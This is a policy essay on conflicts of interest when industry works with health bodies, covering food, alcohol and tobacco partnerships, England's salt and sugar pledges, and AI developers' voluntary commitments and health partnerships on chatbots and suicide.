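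A working group that included several US government agencies then used the principles as its starting point. In 2015, six organisations, including ILSI, endorsed the revised version. Together they represented about 113,000 professionals. The American Public Health Association declined to endorse it. Mialon and colleagues did not assess the quality of the principles, and one of the researchers worked for U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning group that had obtained many of the documents. Still, the letter shows that the companies wanted the principles partly to keep their scientists on government committees. People who later saw the principles under a government department's name would have had little reason to suspect this.

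#### YouTube and the National Academy of Medicine

The closest precedent in the technology industry is better designed. In 2021 the US National Academy of Medicine, which advises on health policy, published *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* with support from YouTube. Kington and five other outside experts wrote the paper, which proposed that credible sources should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. Objectivity included taking steps to limit the influence of financial conflicts of interest.

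The academy had several safeguards. None of the six authors worked for YouTube. The academy sought outside comment and published the principles openly, so other platforms could adopt them and critics could check whether YouTube was following them. The authors also began with nonprofit and government organisations and left commercial sources for later, which meant the academy did not have to judge companies in a project that a company was supporting.

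YouTube began using the principles almost at once. It labelled videos from qualifying health organisations and grouped them near the top of some search results. It later let individual doctors and nurses apply. These changes probably made reliable sources easier to find. But the principles apply to the organisation behind a video, so a hospital's video can qualify without anyone checking its content.

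The question YouTube wanted help with also posed little conflict for its business, because labelling a hospital's videos costs the company almost nothing. The academy's principles did not cover how YouTube's recommendation system chooses the next video, or whether it should recommend popular but misleading health videos less often. The experts could answer the labelling question with complete independence and still leave the more expensive question about recommendations open.

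#### The Partnership on AI workshop

A similar process is now under way for chatbots. On 5 and 6 March 2026 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with 145 member organisations, brought together more than 50 people at OpenAI's New York offices to discuss how chatbots should respond to suicide and self-harm. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft took part, as did mental health groups such as Crisis Text Line and the American Psychological Association, and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to a person or organisation without consent.

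The Partnership is independent of any single developer, but not of the industry as a whole. Large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, founded it in 2016, and it relies on money from companies as well as charitable foundations. It describes itself as neither a trade group nor an advocacy group, and Saltz and Leibowicz stress that their paper from the workshop does not represent any member's views.

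The workshop's venue does not seem to have made the document flattering. Saltz and Leibowicz wrote most of it before the meeting, as background reading for participants. They report that safeguards weaken in long conversations, that a hotline number alone can leave a user without adequate support, and that a product team's wish to keep users talking may conflict with safety. They also say participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems by their own standards. *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026) had made the same argument in the week of the workshop.

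The risk lies more in what the workshop left out. Its organisers excluded external oversight and did not initially focus on enforcement or legal liability. They aimed to draft detailed guidance first on points where participants already agreed, and gave crisis resources as an example. This is a reasonable way to get something done quickly, but developers and clinicians are most likely to agree on changes that cost developers little, such as showing the right helpline number, and least likely to agree on limits to long sessions. A standard drafted this way could therefore be correct but omit the advice that would cost developers most.

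The rule against attribution has a similar drawback. If a developer talks other participants out of a recommendation, the public can't find out which developer it was or what reasons it gave. Partnership on AI's follow-up report, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, draws partly on what company representatives said at the workshop, so readers can't trace those parts to a particular company. But companies facing lawsuits would probably say much less about their failures if anyone could quote them, and mental health groups may learn things at such a meeting that they could not learn elsewhere.

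The Partnership wants to turn the group into a standing advisory body. Publishing the body's funding, agenda and any dissenting views would let outsiders judge its independence, even if its discussions stayed private.

### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the methods of the tobacco industry. They argued that both industries used research money to look socially responsible, influence universities, steer what individual scientists study, and find academics who could be useful to them. At four leading North American universities, more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

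The tobacco industry's record shows how far such methods can go. Mialon and colleagues recount that, from the 1980s, tobacco companies hired respected scientists for a "sound science" programme meant to raise the standard of proof so high that no study could ever show second-hand smoke to be harmful. WHO's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, has a clause to protect health policy from the industry.

The comparison with tobacco works for the industry's methods but less well for its product. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, and tobacco companies hid what they knew about this for decades. A chatbot can help someone find a doctor or get through a bad night, and OpenAI has published unflattering figures about its own users. Excluding AI developers from all health policy would probably also exclude information that could save lives. The Abdallas' figures show who received money, not how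 it affected their work. Research on AI has no equivalent of the Cochrane review, so nobody can say whether a grant from a developer has a larger or smaller effect than one from a drug company.

Developers can also reply that only they have the knowledge and data to make chatbots safer. This is true of some important questions, such as how often a detector misses a suicidal user or how a change in training affects conversations that last for hours. A health body that wrote a standard without consulting developers might require something that doesn't work.

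The reply is much weaker for other questions. Developers usually don't know what happened to a user after the conversation ended, while hospitals, helplines and coroners may. Outside researchers have also found serious faults in chatbots just by sending them test messages. Even where only the developer has the data, that alone is not a reason to let it choose the question, pick the experts or host the meeting.

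Leibowicz and Saltz point out that many organisations working on AI and mental health rely on the same small pool of clinicians and people with experience of a crisis. If a health body excluded everyone who had ever advised a developer, it might lose the people who best understand how chatbots fail. It could instead hear their evidence but leave the drafting and final vote to people without such ties, if it can find enough of them.

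## Voluntary pledges in place of law

Even a well-drafted standard for chatbots does little if developers can ignore it. A health body can ask the government to turn the standard into law or settle for a voluntary pledge, a company's public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. Governments have long used pledges with food and alcohol companies. England's experience is especially useful because it includes salt targets backed by a threat of regulation, pledges that companies largely wrote themselves, and voluntary sugar targets that ran alongside a tax.

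### How a pledge can take the place of a rule

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to limit how long a chatbot may talk to a 14-year-old at night. Developers offer a pledge instead, and the health ministry invites them to help write it. The developers suggest reminders to take a break, which some of their chatbots already show. A year later, they report that 95 percent of long sessions included a reminder. When the bill comes up again, they cite this figure, and lawmakers drop the bill. The developers have kept their promise, but nobody knows whether teenagers are sleeping more or harming themselves less.

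Everyone in this example can be acting in good faith. The ministry consults developers because they know what is technically possible. Each developer avoids promises that would send its users to a competitor, and reports on itself because no one else has the data. The pledge can still be worse than none, because without it the legislature might have passed the bill.

### The Responsibility Deal

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal ran mainly from 2011 to 2015. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who launched it, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* also quotes his argument that companies can reach people in ways that other organisations can't.

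An organisation that joined the Deal signed five general commitments, such as encouraging people to eat more healthily. It then chose from about 40 specific pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work, sent the government a plan for each, and reported on its own progress every year. By May 2017 the Deal had 776 partners. There was no sanction for partners that did nothing or for companies that stayed out.

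Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, found that 16 of the 21 people overseeing the Deal in 2013 came from industry. Two came from charities and other nonprofits, two from government and one from a university. Alcohol companies and their trade associations supplied 11 of the 15 members of the Deal's alcohol group, including its chair.

Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, took part in the early talks on alcohol but refused to sign. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to the industry's conflicts of interest, to weak measures that suited it, and to the lack of a clear plan for companies that broke their promises. Their refusal kept their names off a policy they thought would fail, but it also removed some of the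 people most likely to argue for stronger pledges. Knai and colleagues describe a loop in which industry's influence drove health experts away, leaving industry with more influence.

In one alcohol pledge, companies promised that by December 2013 more than 80 percent of products on shelves would carry the number of alcohol units, official drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy. The pledge was quite precise, but giving people information usually does little to change how much they drink. The food pledges had a similar weakness because they included none of the best-supported ways to improve diets, which are changing prices, restricting marketing and cutting sugar.

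Most of the actions companies reported were also not new. Knai and colleagues judged that the Deal had probably prompted only 11 percent of the actions on alcohol, 15 percent of those on physical activity and 7 percent of those on health at work. For food, the figure was at most 26 percent. One business interviewee guessed that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

These percentages are judgments. For the exercise pledges, *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) explains that the researchers worked from organisations' published plans and progress reports, and that the reports varied in quality. The researchers also had no baseline or comparison group for measuring the Deal's effect on health. But the interviews support the finding that companies mostly pledged what they had already planned. Companies said they joined mainly for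 their reputation and as part of their social responsibility work, and to a lesser extent to avoid regulation. Some food businesses would have preferred a law, because it would have bound their competitors too.

### Salt before and after the Deal

Salt offers a more direct test, because the government measured how much of it people ate before and after the Deal began. From 2003 to 2010 the Food Standards Agency, an independent public body, ran a voluntary programme to get companies to put less salt in food. The agency ran it very differently from the Deal.

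| | Food Standards Agency, 2003–2010 | Responsibility Deal, from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the targets | The agency, for 85 kinds of food | The agency's 2012 targets at first, then industry partners |
| Who checked progress | The agency, which published the results | The health department, from companies' own reports |
| Threat of regulation | Ministers made it repeatedly | No comparable threat |
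| Yearly fall in men's intake | 0.20 grams a day | 0.11 grams a day |
| Yearly fall in women's intake | 0.12 grams a day | 0.07 grams a day |

The intake figures come from a 2019 study based on surveys in which people collected all their urine for 24 hours, the most reliable way to measure salt intake.

Each year of the slower decline added 0.09 grams a day to the gap between the salt men ate and what the old trend predicted. After three years the gap was still small, at 0.27 grams, or about 3 percent of the 9.1 grams a day that men were eating in 2014, according to a news report by Rapaport. At the earlier pace, men would have needed about 16 years from 2014 to reach the recommended maximum of 6 grams, but at the slower pace they would need 28. Women, who were eating 6.7 grams, would need about 10 years instead of 6.

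The researchers then used a computer model to simulate how changes in salt intake affected blood pressure and disease in a population. They attributed about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer to the slowdown between 2011 and 2018. They projected another 26,000 and 3,800 cases, respectively, by 2025 if nothing changed.

These totals assume that salt intake would have kept falling at the same rate. Dariush Mozaffarian of Tufts University told Rapaport that this wasn't clear. Companies may well make the easiest cuts first, and progress would then slow under any policy. When the researchers assumed that the decline would have levelled off somewhat anyway, their estimates fell to 6,100 cases of heart disease and stroke by 2018 and 14,000 afterwards.

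The data were also limited, because only two of the main surveys, in 2011 and 2014, took place after the Deal began, and each survey tested different people. Among the outside scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes of University College London thought the straight-line assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Tom Sanders of King's College London found the modelled benefits of eating less salt surprisingly large and doubted the link with stomach cancer. Sanders declared past work for several food companies, which is relevant but doesn't make his criticism wrong.

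The slowdown is therefore better established than its cause or the number of people it made ill. The comparison suggests that a pledge achieves more when a public body sets the targets and checks the results, and when ministers are visibly ready to regulate. It can't show that laws work better than pledges, because both programmes were voluntary.

### Sugar targets and the soft drinks levy

In 2016 the UK government challenged companies to cut sugar by 20 percent by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake. That year it also announced a levy on soft drinks, which began in April 2018. Companies pay 24 pence a litre on drinks with 8 grams of sugar or more per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on those with less than 5 grams.

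Companies could avoid the levy entirely by changing their recipes, and many did before it took effect. The levy raised £240 million in its first year instead of the £520 million the government had forecast. The shortfall was a good sign for a health policy, because it meant companies had taken out the sugar.

The table gives results from the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), the final official assessment of the food programme.

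| Products | Policy | Target | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Tax | Tax thresholds | Down 46% (2015–2020) |
| Food sold in shops | Voluntary, with a general threat of rules or taxes | Down 20% by 2020 | Down 3.5% (2015–2020) |
| Food sold in cafés and restaurants | Voluntary, with a general threat of rules or taxes | Down 20% by 2020 | Down 0.2% (2017–2020) |
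| Packaged milk drinks | Voluntary, with a threat to extend the levy | Down 20% by 2021 | Down 29.7% (2017–2020) |

*Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* (Hashem, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the total sugar sold in drinks subject to the levy fell by about a third, even though people bought 21 percent more of these drinks. Total sugar sold in the food categories rose by 7 percent, partly because people ate more at home during the pandemic. The reductions in soft drinks have lasted. By 2024 their average sugar content was 47 percent below its 2015 level, and total sugar sold in them was down 39.8 percent, according to Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*.

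The tax probably explains only part of the difference between 46 percent and 3.5 percent. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener, but sugar gives a biscuit or a chocolate bar much of its bulk and texture. Some of the fall in sugar in drinks would probably have happened without the tax. The supermarkets Tesco and Asda had announced plans to cut sugar in their own drinks before the government announced the levy, and *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* concludes that the tax seems to have sped the process up. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* notes that a large public campaign about sugar was running at the same time.

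The food programme also had flaws that a better voluntary programme could have avoided. It set the same 20 percent target for yoghurt, where sugar fell by 13.5 percent, and for chocolate, where it fell by 0.9 percent. It measured the average sugar content of what companies sold, so a company could improve its score without changing a recipe. Sweet spreads seemed to improve by 10 percent, largely because people bought more peanut butter. According to Hashem and colleagues, a company that sold a version of a product advertised as having 30 percent less sugar also had a reason not to cut the sugar in the standard version, because it would then lose the right to make that claim.

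According to Rostas in *Sweet success*, the UK now plans to make large food businesses report on how healthy their sales are and meet targets, and to penalise those that don't comply. If the government goes ahead, binding rules for food will come about a decade after the voluntary sugar targets.

### When pledges work

Milk drinks are the best evidence that a voluntary target can work. The levy originally exempted them, but the Department of Health and Social Care's *Childhood obesity* (2018) warned that the government might end the exemption if producers made too little progress. The government also said it was prepared to use mandatory rules or taxes if food companies fell short, but it didn't name a specific measure. Producers of packaged milk drinks beat their target by 2020, while food companies missed theirs by a wide margin.

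One product group isn't enough to prove that the threat made the difference. The milk drink figures exclude the sugar naturally present in milk, which makes the percentage fall look larger. Sugar in yoghurt drinks, which joined the programme later with the same 20 percent target, had fallen by only 15.2 percent by 2024. In cafés, whose drinks the levy doesn't cover, sugar rose by 12.7 percent in milkshakes but fell by 10.2 percent in other milk-based drinks. Still, the contrast with food is large and fits what happened with salt.

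The UK government then decided to tax milk drinks anyway, from January 2028. Its *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) acknowledged the producers' progress but concluded that they could cut more sugar and that other soft drink makers deserved equal treatment. The decision may be good for children's health, but it could also make the next threat of a tax less effective, because companies have now seen that meeting a voluntary target doesn't necessarily spare them one.

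Knai and colleagues list several other conditions, drawn from earlier research. Targets should be measurable, serve public health and be independently monitored, and companies that miss them should face consequences. The leading companies should take part, and scientists and civil society should help set the targets. Many leading companies joined the Responsibility Deal, but it had no independent monitoring or consequences for failure.

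Evidence from other countries is less clear. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of seven partnerships in four countries and found mixed results, including on whether companies had reduced the salt in their products. The recurring criticisms were similar to those of the Deal: narrow scope, little that companies weren't already doing, and poor monitoring. Two of the Deal's evaluators, Knai and Petticrew, also worked on this review, so it isn't entirely independent of the earlier evaluation.

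### What AI developers have promised

OpenAI and Meta made their main promises about teenagers in crisis in late summer 2025. A week after Adam Raine's parents sued it, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when ChatGPT detects a teenager in "acute distress", as the Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Meta pledge fixes, parental control after teen suicide* (2025) reported. It also promised to send conversations showing such distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and follow mental health guidelines more reliably. Meta promised its chatbots would refer teenagers to experts instead of discussing self-harm, and would avoid romantic conversations with them, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

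The table adds OpenAI's 2026 promise about advertisements because it also concerned mental health.

| Promise | Target | Deadline | Outside check | Penalty | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: parental controls and distress alerts | None for how many cases the alerts should catch | About a month | None | None | Yes, OpenAI introduced the controls |
| OpenAI: reasoning models for acute distress | None | "Soon" | None | None | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |
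| Meta: referring teenagers to experts | None | None | None | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI: no advertisements near health or mental health topics | A clear rule | From launch | None | None | In part, since OpenAI relaxed the rule on medical advice two months later |

OpenAI quickly did much of what it said it would do. But its promises about distress were to add features, and a company can add a feature that protects few people. Parents who know an alert exists still can't tell how often it misses a suicidal teenager or alarms a family for no reason. The same problem arose in 2026 with Trusted Contact, which OpenAI had launched but NPR's reporter struggled to find.

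Promises about teenagers also depend on knowing who is a teenager. KnowTechie reported that OpenAI had begun testing a model that estimates a user's age and automatically turns on the teenage safeguards. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18, a stricter rule, but that rule protects only the teenagers the company identifies. A measurable pledge would state the maximum share of under-18s that a system may miss and let someone outside the company test whether the system stays within that limit.

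The companies' largest joint commitment concerns the safety of the most advanced AI and has little to do with people in crisis. President Trump published the accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It includes independent audits, an outside check that the 2025 promises on teenagers lacked. But the CBS News report *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes it as voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. It is also too recent to judge whether the companies are keeping it. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the United States will stick to self-regulation for major developers. The administration may have preferred that anyway, so the accord didn't necessarily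 replace a law, but it does weaken any federal threat to regulate.

The threat of state legislation is much stronger, since states are already passing chatbot laws. A company facing different rules in each state might accept a demanding national pledge, or offer a weak one, in the hope of discouraging more state laws.

Some groups are trying to agree on more detailed standards. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026) proposes that developers, other companies that use chatbots, clinicians and children's advocates reach consensus on safeguards for young users. This group is broader than the one that ran the Responsibility Deal, but if everyone has to agree, any company can block the safeguard that would cost it most. Crisis Text Line is helping to write standards on self-harm and emotional manipulation, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *A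 new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards*. These standards could supply the targets that the 2025 promises lacked, though developers could still ignore them.

Torney (2025), speaking for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the US Senate in *Testimony of Robbie Torney* that voluntary commitments would not solve the problem because the platforms profit from teenagers' emotional dependency. This argument is more convincing for session limits than for correct helpline numbers.

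### The case for pledges

Speed is the strongest argument for a pledge. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of promising them. The soft drinks levy took two years from announcement to first payment, and its extension to milk drinks will take slightly longer. Developers may replace a model several times in that period, and a rule written for one model's failures may not suit the next. But a pledge saves time only if it gets a company to do something new. Lansley also promised speed, and the Deal mostly produced actions that companies had already planned.

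A pledge is also easier to correct than a law, which is valuable when good practice is uncertain. Even the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed about which replies were good. KnowTechie reported that OpenAI had entirely barred conversations about suicide with teenagers. This might prevent some dangerous replies, but it might also leave a frightened teenager with no one to talk to. If the ban does harm, OpenAI can lift it within days, whereas a legislature might need a year or more to repeal a similar law. But a company can just as easily drop a safeguard that works if it drives users away.

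A law can leave open what a chatbot should say. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a duty of care, which generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Clinicians could then revise the details as evidence improved, while the company remained legally responsible for the result. But "reasonable" is vague, and until courts have decided some cases, a cautious developer might have its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with anyone.

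Where even the broad aim is uncertain, a government could copy the approach used for milk drinks by setting a voluntary target with a deadline and specifying the law it would pass if companies missed it. It could give chatbot developers a year to reduce the share of suicidal users who get no useful referral. A health body would choose the measure, and someone outside the industry would collect the results. The threat would be more credible if the government had already drafted the law.

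## What a health body's endorsement does for a company and for public trust

Companies joined England's Responsibility Deal mainly for their reputation, and an AI developer can also improve its reputation by working with a health body. Few people choosing a chatbot can test how it would respond to a suicidal user. If they see a health ministry's logo on the app, they may assume that the ministry has tested it.

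### How a name can reassure too much

A company can borrow a health body's credibility without asking for a formal endorsement. It may display the body's logo, announce a product at a joint event, or write that it developed a feature "with" the body's experts. Users can't tell from any of this what the experts examined or whether the company followed their advice.

Suppose a national helpline checks the phone numbers that a chatbot gives to users in crisis, and the developer then advertises "crisis support developed with the national helpline". The statement is true, but a father whose daughter talks to the chatbot every night may take it to mean that the helpline considers those conversations safe, even though its staff have never looked at one.

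OpenAI's statement that it consulted more than 170 mental health experts could mislead people in a similar way. Readers could easily assume that the experts had approved ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not say so. Open Access Government's *ChatGPT and suicide prevention in the age of digital technology* (2025) repeated the statement alongside the company's claim that its newer model gave better replies. It also described a study in which safety features failed once users changed the context of a harmful request.

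US regulators have not authorised any AI chatbot to support mental health, so a health body's logo may be the closest thing to official approval that an American user sees. A leaflet stays the same after a ministry approves it, but a developer can replace the model behind a chatbot after the health body has examined it and still keep the logo.

Endorsements can help users too. If a health body had tested several chatbots thoroughly, naming the safer ones would be a public service, because people would otherwise have to rely on advertising.

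### Food companies and the Mexican government

Food and drink companies have attached their names to public health programmes in Mexico, where a national health survey found that about three-quarters of adults are overweight or obese. *Public-Private Partnerships in Mexico* (Carriedo, Ojeda and colleagues, 2024) examines four partnerships between these companies and public authorities.

| Partnership | Company | What it provided | What the partners counted |
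|---|---|---|---|
| Centros de Hidratación | Coca-Cola | Drinking fountains in schools | Fountains installed |
| Ponte al 100 | Coca-Cola | Fitness tests, with advice on exercise and diet | Tests completed |
| Nestlé por Niños Saludables | Nestlé | Nutrition lessons and teacher training | Children and schools reached |
| Agua, Saneamiento y Salud | PepsiCo | Money for rural water supplies | People with new or better access to water |

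The researchers analysed 170 documents, 22 of them obtained through 50 freedom of information requests. They also interviewed 25 people, including experts, programme staff and members of civil society groups. They compared what the companies and the authorities said about each programme's aims and results, and checked whether the partners had followed principles such as transparency and accountability.

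The researchers concluded that the partnerships had produced minimal gains for public health while making the companies more credible. Outside evaluators had examined three of the programmes, but the researchers found no complete public evaluation of any programme's effect on health. For example, Coca-Cola could report how many people had taken a fitness test, but neither the company nor the government reported whether those people had become more active.

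Some agreements required the authorities to acknowledge the sponsor. Coca-Cola's name appeared on a silver plate beside school fountains, and Nestlé's logo appeared on teaching materials. Programme staff told the researchers about this branding but did not consider it inappropriate. In other places the sponsor was almost invisible. One interviewee said that only the head of the school knew who had paid for the fountains, and that the head decided whether to tell parents. Parents who saw the plate could at least ask why a soft drink company was involved.

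The authorities also had little means of checking the companies' claims. Nestlé announced that its programme had reached more than 4.5 million children, focusing especially on places including the State of Mexico. When the researchers asked that state's education authority for records of the programme, it said it had none available.

The study gives better evidence of poor record-keeping than of greater credibility for the companies. Carriedo and colleagues did not survey parents or shoppers, so they could not measure whether the branding changed anyone's opinion of Coca-Cola or Nestlé. Only three interviewees represented the government and two the private sector. The researchers chose the four cases deliberately, so the results may not apply to other partnerships. A programme can also do good without anyone evaluating it. For example, a school with no safe drinking water benefits from a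 fountain even if it carries a company's name.

### Public Health England and Drinkaware

On 10 September 2018, Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, launched the Drink Free Days campaign with the charity Drinkaware. The campaign encouraged drinkers aged 40 to 64 to go without alcohol on more days of the week. Drinkaware paid for the advertising, while PHE gave advice and let the campaign use its One You health brand.

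The alcohol industry provides over 90 percent of Drinkaware's income. Public Health England (2018) nonetheless called it an "independent educational charity" in their joint launch announcement. In a blog post the same day, the agency acknowledged that the industry "partly funded" the charity, which understated the industry's share. The claim of independence had some basis, because Drinkaware had removed industry representatives from its board after a review in 2013.

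Ian Gilmore, a professor of medicine who co-chaired PHE's alcohol leadership board, resigned over the partnership. Members of the board had raised concerns with PHE's chief executive in late August, according to Drink and Drugs News' *PHE alcohol adviser resigns over industry partnership*. In a letter, 46 experts warned that the campaign would "significantly damage the credibility" of PHE (Weaver, 2018, *Public Health England urged to rethink campaign linked to alcohol industry*).

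In *Public Health England’s capture by the alcohol industry*, Gilmore, Bauld and Britton argued that drinks companies would pay for a campaign to reduce drinking because they expected it to fail, or to distract from measures they feared more, such as a minimum price for alcohol. They also thought the industry would gain working relationships with PHE's staff and perhaps a say in later policy. They offered no internal documents as evidence of these motives, though their account fits the tobacco industry's long use of voluntary agreements in the UK.

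PHE replied that Drinkaware's website had more than 9 million visits a year and could reach people the agency wanted to help. PHE also promised to pay for its own evaluation. John Newton, its director of health improvement, argued that without PHE the industry's advice might have dominated the campaign. He said the agency's independence had "not been damaged one iota". Drinkaware insisted that it did not speak for the industry.

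Three studies help test these claims. Public Health England's *Drink Free Days campaign 2018* (2019) summarises the evaluation the agency had promised. *Local Government Stakeholder Perceptions of Legitimacy and Conflict of Interest* covers the local officials whom the agency expected to promote the campaign. *Co-regulation and Alcohol Industry Political Strategy* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) examines what the industry gained.

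| Group or source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social media users | Analysis of online discussion | Very little discussion, and no sign that public views of PHE had worsened |
| Organisations that deal with PHE | Survey of 313 | 14 raised the partnership unprompted, and their views were mixed |
| Local public health leaders | 25 replies from 118 people invited | 13 did not promote the campaign; 10 thought the partnership was not legitimate and 6 thought it was |
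| News coverage | 88 items | 12 mentioned how far Drinkaware relied on industry money |

The loss of credibility that experts warned about seems to have occurred mainly among experts. But the lack of public outcry is weak evidence that the partnership was harmless, because most people probably knew nothing about it. Many who saw the campaign were wrong about who was behind it. In a YouGov survey for Drinkaware, only about one drinker in 20 both recalled advertising about cutting down and could name the charity as its source. People who stop trusting an agency may also never say so online.

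The loss of support among local officials mattered in practice because PHE relied on them to spread the message. One director of public health wrote to colleagues asking them not to promote the campaign. However, only five of the 25 officials who replied to the survey said that Drinkaware's involvement had affected their decision, while nine said it had not. Some officials interviewed had campaigns of their own or too little money to take on another. One director, who recalled saying earlier in the interview that they wouldn't touch Drinkaware "with a bargepole", admitted that they probably would if it paid for local messages. With so few replies, the survey can't show how common any of these views were.

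Drinks companies made almost no direct use of the campaign for publicity. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of it on the websites of eight major producers, and only one of the 60 tweets they collected came from a producer. Drinkaware itself gained more, because some news reports presented it as a public health body and did not ask its critics for comment. Several interviewees thought Public Health England (PHE) had given the charity credibility while damaging its own.

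The researchers argue that the companies' silence suited them, because Drinkaware is more persuasive when it appears independent. That may be right, but it is hard to disprove, because if the companies had boasted about the campaign, that would also have counted as evidence that they were using it.

One interviewee from a charity blamed the critics instead, arguing that a public quarrel among health experts weakened the campaign's message and made the field look divided. A fifth of the heavier drinkers surveyed said the campaign had prompted them to take some action, but reported drinking did not fall significantly across the population. PHE considered this unsurprising for a short campaign with a media budget of £1.1 million.

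### The Global Fund and Heineken

A health body's reputation can also suffer because of what its partner does elsewhere. In January 2018 the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, announced a partnership with the brewer Heineken. It defended the choice by saying that Heineken knew how to distribute goods across Africa, where the fund needed to get health supplies to people. Health groups objected that heavy drinking makes HIV and tuberculosis harder to control.

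The fund suspended the partnership in March, after reports that the women Heineken used to promote its beer faced sexual exploitation and risks to their health. Young women in Africa are among the people most at risk of HIV, so the fund could hardly ignore the company's sales methods, even though the reports had nothing to do with the quality of its logistics advice. A health body that advises a chatbot developer on crisis replies could face a similar choice if the developer's product harmed children in some other way.

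### WHO's chatbot

On 2 April 2024, the World Health Organization introduced S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. By offering it to the public, the WHO went further than lending its logo to a company. The chatbot appeared as a human-like avatar made by Soul Machines, a New Zealand company, and discussed subjects such as mental health, smoking and healthy eating in eight languages.

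Nix (2024) soon reported mistakes by the chatbot, S.A.R.A.H., in *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information*. S.A.R.A.H. said that the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in clinical trials, although the US regulator had approved it in January 2023. The model's training data ended in September 2021. When a user asked whether hepatitis deaths were rising, the chatbot gave figures from WHO's own recent report only after the user asked again. It could not tell a radiologist where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC.

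WHO had warned on its website that the answers "may not always be accurate", and described S.A.R.A.H. as an early prototype. WHO's director of digital health, Alain Labrique, said such tools could not replace a trained clinician. WHO had also programmed the chatbot to avoid subjects outside its remit, including specific drugs, though the answer about lecanemab suggests that it didn't always avoid them.

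These examples don't show how often S.A.R.A.H. was wrong, and none involved a user in crisis. Still, people consult WHO because they expect it to be right, and many will give more weight to its name than to a warning about accuracy. WHO could restrict the subjects the chatbot discussed or take it offline, but it could not retrain OpenAI's model.

The arrangement also gave WHO a secondary interest, because strong criticism of OpenAI's models would have reflected badly on its own chatbot. WHO had published ethics guidance on AI models for health earlier that year. There is no evidence that this interest influenced WHO. In 2026 it publicised the Delft workshop's recommendation to treat all use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, a position that did not favour developers.

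None of the research on Drinkaware or the Mexican partnerships tested what happens when a health body endorses a chatbot. An experiment could show people the same chatbot with and without a health body's logo, have it give some wrong answers, and measure how much people trust it and how often they notice the mistakes. If the logo made people trust correct advice more, it could be useful. If it also made them less likely to question dangerous advice, the health body would need much stronger evidence of safety before allowing a company to use the logo.

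### The International Association for Suicide Prevention

A health organisation can work with a developer and still criticise the industry. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), a membership organisation that works closely with WHO, has a partnership with Anthropic. IASP's AI taskforce plans guidance for technology companies, governments and practitioners, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*.

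In May 2026 the association held an event on AI and suicide prevention in Geneva, during WHO's annual assembly. According to IASP's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026), the organisers left technology companies and governments off the panels to keep the discussion independent. The announcement named ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's Claude as chatbots that distressed children were asking for advice. A representative of Crisis Text Line, one of the co-hosts, warned that chatbots were referring people to human services without coordination, clinical standards or funding for those services.

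IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026) called for a properly funded handoff from the chatbot to a trained person, and for investment in the services that receive these users. These priorities would cost developers more than adding a logo or a list of phone numbers. The association also raised concerns at the assembly about the technology industry's influence. It wanted regulation to cover the design of whole systems as well as individual prompts and pieces of content, which would give governments more power over chatbots and carry its own risks.

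## When governments use health bodies to control what chatbots say

A government with power over chatbots can use it to protect people in crisis or to hide health information it dislikes. Health bodies are a convenient way to do this because people trust them and developers already take their advice. The health body has its own conflict of interest, because its head may depend on a politician for the job and the budget.

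Suppose a health minister distrusts antidepressants, and the ministry asks a developer to stop its chatbot from mentioning them to depressed teenagers. The ministry is also deciding whether to renew its contract with the developer for 40,000 software licences, which at $40 a month each is worth about $19 million a year. The developer's doctors may think the request is wrong, but the company could lose the contract if it refuses, and agreeing would cost it almost nothing.

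A developer has little reason to resist advice that takes little effort to follow, even if it is bad and politically motivated. A ministry could remove a support line for gay teenagers from its list of approved helplines, and a developer that copies the list might never notice.

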